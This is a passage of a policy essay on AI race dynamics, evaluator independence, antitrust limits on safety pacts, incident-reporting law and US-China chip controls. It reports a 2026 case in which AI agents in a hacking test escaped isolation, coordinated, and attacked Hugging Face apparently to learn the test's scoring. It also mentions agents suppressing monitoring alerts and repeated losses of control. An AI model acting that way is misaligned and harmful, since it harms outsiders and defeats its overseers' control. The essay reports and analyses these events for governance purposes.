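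They find that openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners to get slightly ahead, so two states that know they are close have less reason to do it. In the example they plot, which sets enmity at 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous once decisiveness exceeds 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives it about 95%. No one knows whether AI development is more or less decisive than that. A company that expected AI to automate its research might think a small lead would soon become a large one, which would make the race highly decisive.

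Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical examples. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States knew it was slightly behind and hurried its own satellite program. South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons and avoided setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far its program had progressed. These cases fit the view that openness is dangerous when competitors are close.

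Secrecy did more harm in the missile race of the same period. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. The researchers chose their four cases to illustrate their own model, so the cases can't confirm it, and the missile race involved a false boast as well as a secret. The race still gives good reason to doubt that hiding capabilities keeps rivals calm, because they may imagine something worse than the truth.

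### Promises that rivals can check

The race models concern what competitors know about each other's capabilities. They don't justify hiding a failed safeguard or a badly run test, unless the details would also reveal how capable an AI model is. They also leave out regulators, customers and the public, who can punish a careless developer only if they hear about its carelessness.

The teams in the basic model also cannot make binding promises. Suppose the two close competitors, with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7, have an enmity of 0.5 and know each other's capabilities. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%, and the outcome is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to its rival. Both would be much better off if they took full precautions, because the leader would still win and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the rival.

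A promise alone would not hold, however. If the leader kept it, the rival could secretly lower its safety level to 0.89, win the race, and get an outcome worth 0.89. The leader would expect this and cut its precautions first. Inspectors who could confirm both teams' precautions would remove the problem. They would need facts about safety but would not have to share either team's methods with the other.

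Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements of this kind and concede that secrecy can make them harder to reach by undermining trust. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact, needing no outside enforcer, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The leader can therefore secure restraint by sharing knowledge, a possibility the simpler models leave out.

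### Who checks the evaluators

Confidential disclosure seems to suit both sides of the argument. An evaluator sees the developer's methods and test results, the public gets a conclusion, and rivals learn little that would help them. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has proposed tiers of disclosure, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Suleyman called in September for similar disclosure to "responsible third parties", although he told Herrera that finding a neutral third party was still one of the obstacles.

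A trustworthy evaluator can resolve part of the conflict between secrecy and transparency by confirming that a company's tests were sound without telling a competitor how to train a better model. But the public then has to trust the evaluator as well as the company, and often can't examine either's evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't deserve that trust in its present position. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks,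 but banks can't remove those supervisors.

METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. An organization that wanted only to please Anthropic probably would not have published that. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the later assessment, and it doesn't need Anthropic's money, since it reports raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, and its willingness to criticize, though valuable, can't replace a right of access.

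Evaluators don't always check what the company leaves out. METR's updated review (2026) of the same risk report notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several developers, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear. These conditions are reasonable for a voluntary exercise, but they let the company decide what counts as a secret.

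Each organization that holds a developer's secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers involved discuss an unreleased model, and they use codenames. In two security incidents this year, attackers stole a key to public models from METR and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Sharing secrets with a dozen evaluators would provide more independent opinions but make theft harder to prevent.

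Evaluators would be easier to trust if a second one analyzed the same confidential evidence without seeing the first one's conclusions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI's four assessors will be less able to check one another's findings if each studies a different question.

Companies could also send the unredacted reports to someone they don't control. The board committee that will receive Transluce's findings is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of OpenAI. A regulator with a legal right to the full report could judge whether a redaction protected a trade secret or just spared the company embarrassment. Legislatures and courts already oversee regulators, and a developer can't end the arrangement when it dislikes what the regulator finds.

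## When law discourages companies from cooperating or admitting failures

If a developer agrees with its rivals to go slower, or publishes an account of its own accident, that agreement or account may be used against it in court. Most of this law is much older than frontier AI. Containment programs call for leading companies to hold back together, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to. Suleyman's eighth step calls for laboratories to admit their failures, even though a state can sue over an accident under consumer-protection and nuisance law.

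### Why a joint slowdown is legally risky

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for coordination within days of each other. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On September 12, Dario Amodei published a plan to slow AI development. Two days later, Suleyman released a code of conduct for Microsoft's models and told Herrera that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant disclosing capabilities to third parties. He said that he and other chief executives had discussed safety and the pace of development for years, but he did not say whether Microsoft would join a pact.

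Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can generally slow down or withhold a model on its own. If rivals agree to do so, customers lose the better product that one of them might have released to beat the others. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to slow down could fall into either category.

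Safety is a difficult defense even under the more lenient test. A professional society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because a defendant cannot justify a restraint by saying that competition itself is harmful. Developers would be making a similar argument if they said that racing makes AI dangerous.

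The first test came on September 18, within a week of Amodei's plan, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), they built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses, and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

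Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's statement as proof that the companies knew the risk and Altman's as proof of intent. Their allegations are unproven, and discussing a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep such discussions private, which would prevent outsiders from judging whether they are about safety.

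### Safer ways to cooperate

Rivals can do a good deal together without agreeing to compete less.

| What rivals do together | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about attacks and weaknesses | Low | It helps each company protect its own product |
| Develop common safety tests | Low if each company decides how to act on the results | Customers can compare products more easily |
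| Give capability results to a neutral third party | Low to moderate | The risk rises if the third party passes them to rivals |
| Exchange training plans or release dates | High | Each company learns when it can safely wait |
| Agree on a release date or a limit on capability | Highest | The agreement itself restricts competition |

Companies already do what is in the first two rows of the table. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Suleyman's proposal belongs in the third row, so it is legally safer than an agreement on the pace of AI development.

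American law gives some of this work extra protection. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 statute added an antitrust exemption for such sharing, but it lapsed in 2025 and Congress then revived it only temporarily. Another statute requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. These protections generally don't cover restrictions on the members' other research, so they would do little for a slowdown pact.

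The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defense. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

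The EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, with a general exception for those that improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. The European Commission publishes guidelines on standards and other cooperation between rivals, and can give companies informal guidance on new questions.

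In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to their work on a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers could agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, but they would risk a fine if they agreed not to exceed the legal minimum for safety.

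### A cartel in the name of safety

Companies have asked for more than these protections. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that they wanted to keep smaller competitors out. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, but the consumers who sued in September could still point out that Congress had not enacted one.

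Suspicion of cooperation between AI companies has a precedent in 1969, when the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research program on smog to delay pollution controls for more than a decade. The companies settled without admitting the allegation. The program had looked like cooperation in the public interest, and regulators relied on the industry to tell them what was technically possible. Regulators rely on AI developers in a similar way, and a pause among today's leading developers would also protect their lead and save them a great deal of money on computing.

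Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But the two requests are compatible, because a company that thinks the race is dangerous would want a law, and permission to coordinate until it passed.

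For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether a safety-motivated slowdown needs special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one recalled the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop private plaintiffs, like the four consumers, from suing.

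Competition law is an obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies to slow down, but a much smaller one to containment as a whole. Rivals can legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and once it passes, they don't need an agreement with each other to follow it. The obstacle matters most if AI becomes dangerous before legislatures act. In that case, a temporary exemption from competition law could help if it required government supervision and public terms, and barred the companies from discussing prices or customers.

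### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second conflict concerns what happens to a company after it admits a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

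The attack began on July 11. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. On July 21, OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". It then let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices for six days between late July and mid-August. When they complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

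METR and OpenAI published separate reports on August 26. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the scope and could redact any non-public information. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

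METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission is unusually credible because an evaluator has little to gain by making it, and it shows that fear of silencing companies can soften a report before any court is involved.

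California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16, he sued.

### What California's complaint rests on

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Most of the accusations concern what the company did before the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, removed protections that its public models have, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

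He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the specific charge that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for. If that claim succeeds, publishing a framework will have legal consequences even outside SB 53. Other developers could then increase their monitoring or commit to less in their frameworks.

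The remaining accusation is that OpenAI disclosed too little. It told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but according to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference might partly reflect later discoveries or a broader definition. Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling.

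In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to fix it. No court has yet decided who is right.

### Silence or care

Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures as evidence, though he is not suing the company for disclosing the attack. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer at another company could conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

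Silence was hardly an option in July, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack. A company has more reason to hide an incident when an agent escapes and nobody outside notices. Suppose the company expects to lose $20 million if it discloses the incident, and $100 million if it hides the incident and someone finds out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding the incident costs $10 million on average, which is cheaper than disclosing it. If the chance rises to 30%, the average cost of hiding it rises to $30 million, and disclosure becomes the cheaper choice.

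A legislature can therefore encourage candor by making disclosure less risky, increasing the penalty for concealment, or making hidden failures more likely to be discovered. It shouldn't make disclosure less risky by forgiving the accident itself, since a company that faces no penalty for accidents has less reason to prevent them. The California suit makes disclosure riskier because prosecutors can quote what a company discloses, but it also makes concealment riskier because prosecutors have shown that they will demand the full list.

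Liability would undermine the culture of openness only if the lost information added more risk than the extra care removed. By early December, three weeks after the suit, it was too early to tell whether it would. It would be a bad sign if other developers published fewer incidents without better safeguards to explain the drop, or if a developer refused to invite outside investigators after the next accident. Earlier lawsuits had not stopped OpenAI from talking to outsiders. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a June suit that accused the company of concealing risks and suppressing internal warnings, and OpenAI still brought in METR the following month.

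### How aviation protects people who report

Suleyman's model for the cultural layer is aviation, which built its openness partly on legal protection. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

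The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots might not trust the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes warnings and a searchable database.

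The protection is narrow. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record a finding, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no FAA violation in the previous five years and must prove that they sent the report within ten days.

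Under a separate FAA program, an airline that breaks a rule generally avoids a fine if the violation was inadvertent and the airline reports it before the FAA finds out, stops it at once, and carries out a lasting fix. This program is a closer model for AI developers, because the company is usually the party that needs an incentive to report.

Neither program would have excused the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed an outsider and is closer to an accident than a near miss. After an aviation accident, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause. American law bars its report from use in lawsuits for damages, though victims can still sue on other evidence. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of AI incidents, which would include interviewing staff and rerunning the models involved. A similar bar on using the findings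 in court might make companies more willing to cooperate.

Aviation's approach would help most with near misses. An agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage can reveal the same weakness as one that attacks another company. But anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A report that described an unusual test or model might identify the company.

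### Incident reports under SB 53 and RAISE

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents rather than rewarding them for doing so. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. A shorter deadline gives officials more time to warn others, but the first report will often be incomplete. OpenAI's and METR's understanding of the July attack, for example, was still changing a month later.

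California's definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way over whether OpenAI had to report it. Many of the other 80 incidents could fall outside the definition more easily.

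SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized yearly summaries. New York's freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets. Confidentiality protects a company from its rivals and from bad publicity but gives it no immunity. California's law has nothing like the FAA's waiver, so a company that reports an incident may be giving prosecutors evidence to start a case. But failing to report a covered incident is itself a violation.

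That duty works only if someone might notice when a company fails to report, so employees are important. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report. The protection covers only employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, so a contractor or an engineer on another team may not have it. RAISE has no comparable section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

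### Gag clauses and public campaigns

Before these laws, contracts often determined what AI company employees could reveal. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company or mention the agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the company's governance team, refused anyway. After the report, Altman apologized, and OpenAI released former employees from the clauses. Anthropic also dropped similar terms it had included in some severance agreements.

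Within days of the publicity, the employees got what they had been unable to get privately. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to stop using such clauses and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 closes part of that gap by protecting warnings about catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law. Companies still use ordinary confidentiality agreements, and nobody outside the companies knows how often those agreements keep a safety concern private.

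Public campaigns can encourage companies to hide failures as well as to disclose them. In 2025, the campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office because the company had released a model without promptly publishing a full safety report. A company can answer that complaint by publishing. But if campaigners attack whichever company has just reported the most incidents, its rivals learn to report fewer. A company that reports 80 incidents might be careless, or it might have looked harder than a company that found five. Campaigners can't tell which without knowing how many tests each company ran and how closely it watched them, so they would do best to demand that information.

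## Export controls and international cooperation on AI safety

As part of his program, Suleyman calls on governments to use choke points in the chip supply chain and to negotiate limits on AI with other countries. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, and in September 2026 it agreed to a regular dialogue with Beijing on AI risks. Critics of the restrictions think they make the talks harder, while some supporters think China would have little reason to talk without them.

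### What the chip controls restrict

The controls cover the powerful data center chips used to train and run large AI models, and the equipment for making such chips. Exporters need a license from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which generally refuses licenses to send the best chips to China. The rules also apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, so they bind TSMC in Taiwan as well as Nvidia.

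The first US rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the data exchange. A year later the United States stopped relying on the second limit, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the United States also restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

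In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some AI models. Industry and American allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. The Trump administration also blocked exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer.

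The largest concession came in January 2026, when the administration approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 while still barring more advanced designs. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure the rules use. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a license and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

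Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the bureau released a rule that requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of chips, so the rule leaves Chinese customers enough computing power to run a modest service but not to compete with frontier developers.

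Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the House had already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access. Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China. A future president who wanted to trade chips for something else would then need both Congress and China to accept the deal.

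### The case that controls undermine cooperation

The charge against the controls rests on three premises:

1. Chip controls signal hostility toward China.
2. Hostility makes China less willing to cooperate on AI safety.
3. Keeping AI safe requires China's cooperation.

If all three are true, the controls add some risk. They could still be worth having, because they may also keep dangerous capabilities from spreading or give the leading country time to take precautions. The controls undermine cooperation, in the strict sense, only if the lost cooperation adds more risk than the controls remove.

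### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI in November 2023, one month after Washington tightened the chip rules. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Chinese government's account of the meeting included a protest against American restrictions. There was no second round of talks, but Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

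The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking" and described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The news site Domino Theory reported that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the following week that there would be a dialogue but gave no details.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement, which mentions the AI session in one sentence alongside tariffs and investment. That setting made it easy for either side to link AI safety to chips. Bessent was meanwhile promoting a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026)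 reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington days later, agreeing to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would call for using it, or what each country would have to tell the other. The leaders also agreed on a memorandum about military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Both governments said the next AI session would take place by November.

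玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators and described what the talks might cover. The two countries would first need a common scale of risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. The account also called for more countries to have a voice. On the American side, Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

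It is doubtful that the November session took place. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It doesn't mention a session of the dialogue, and neither did Bessent when he listed the trip's achievements. On November 24, a Caixin column by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as due that month. Officials could have met quietly, since the Chinese ministry announced the September session only after it was over. But by early December there was no public sign of a November session or any results from it.

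Bessent said the two presidents agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would be broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. So far the main evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account, and he said once that it covered "any military decisions" and once that it covered major actions. The Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms.

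| Date | Chip rules | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Tightened | Leaders agree to hold talks |
| May 2024 | Strict | One round in Geneva, without result |
| November–December 2024 | Tightened after the Lima meeting | Leaders agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule shelved | None |
| January 2026 | H200 allowed | None |
| May 2026 | H200 still the limit | Leaders agree to a dialogue |
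| September 2026 | H200 still the limit | First session, incident channel agreed |
| November 2026 | Remote access restricted | Leaders agree on humans in major military operations, according to Bessent |

### Whether the controls put China off

China objects to the controls, as its delegation made plain in Geneva. On November 16, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. Asked whether the agreement would affect the coming summit, Mao said only that the two sides were in contact.

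But some of the hostility may come from how Americans talk about the controls. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, criticizes a policy memo that Anthropic published in May, arguing that a strategy which publicly treats Chinese progress as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". A government could soften the language without changing any thresholds, but this would not remove the offense entirely, since Chinese officials can see that the rules are meant to keep China behind.

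China also uses trade controls. In December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In 2025 it restricted rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Beijing therefore knows that a country can restrict a strategic good and still want to negotiate. In these cases it retaliated through trade rather than by refusing to discuss safety.

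In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. This is good evidence that hostility can halt cooperation on safety, at least when the dispute is over something Beijing cares about more than chips.

The AI talks disprove the simplest charge against chip controls, that they make such talks impossible. Advanced chips remained under export controls through every meeting in the table. The strongest counterexample is Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, where Xi called for more coordination on AI safety even though the remote-access rule took effect that day.

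This case is hard to interpret, though. Xi had strong reasons to receive Trump whatever happened to chips, since he was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and had a trade truce to protect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who expected both sides to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. If officials did put off the November session on AI, it may have been because of the new rule or because they ran out of time, but neither government has said.

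The easing of controls doesn't settle the matter either. The two governments agreed to a new dialogue four months after Washington allowed exports of the H200, but the dialogue's revival had other plausible causes, and nobody can tell how much the H200 decision contributed. Singer mentions that frontier models had begun finding software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, which gave both governments something to fear. China had started investing more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. The two countries had also reached a trade truce.

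The sequence also doesn't show what the talks would have been like without any controls. The Geneva delegations might have discussed testing standards and met again, or China might have sent nobody because it had nothing to ask for. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, thinks China treats America's wish to talk as a chance to win concessions that would let it catch up. The Geneva talks are equally consistent with his view and with the opposite view, that the controls spoiled a conversation about safety.

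The effect of export controls probably depends on the kind of cooperation. An incident channel is most useful between countries that distrust each other, and it requires them to give up very little. Exchanging test methods takes more trust because a method can reveal what a model can do. Singer would leave out the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, and any specialized biology knowledge that developers put into them. A limit on model capabilities would need inspections, and a government that suspects its rival of trying to hold it back will be slow to let the rival's inspectors in. The record from 2024 to 2026 contains an agreement on a channel, two statements about human control and some plans to talk about testing, but no agreement of the kind that export controls would be most likely to prevent.

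### How much safety depends on China

McGuire's answer to the critics is that the United States needs a large lead more than an agreement. He would pair a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". The United States could then work out the rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them. Anthropic adds in its memo that if Chinese models erased that lead, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and check them less, and both governments might hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

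This argument follows the same logic as the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader that is far enough ahead can take full precautions. But in that model, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, which buy the same chips it does. When Anthropic weakened its safety framework in February 2026, Kaplan blamed competitors who were racing ahead, and controls on China do not slow the American ones. Anthropic also gains commercially when its Chinese competitors lack chips. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence that the lead results in more caution.

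So far, Washington has not used the time bought by the US lead over China to make stricter AI rules. In September, with the United States ahead, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A supporter of the controls could reply that he would have been even more reluctant if China had been level. That may be right, but it would mean the lead has only prevented something worse. The state laws did come in during this period, but their sponsors don't seem to have waited for the gap with China to widen.

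Bessent believes the American lead in AI makes the talks with China possible. In May, according to Domino Theory, he told CNBC that the discussions would be different if China had such a lead over the United States. However, the United States was also ahead in 2024, and the Geneva talks went nowhere. A lead may help, but something else had to change first. Bessent's position is unusual because his department is involved in both the export controls and the talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue. This means that the people who restrict the chips at least know what the negotiators are trying to get.

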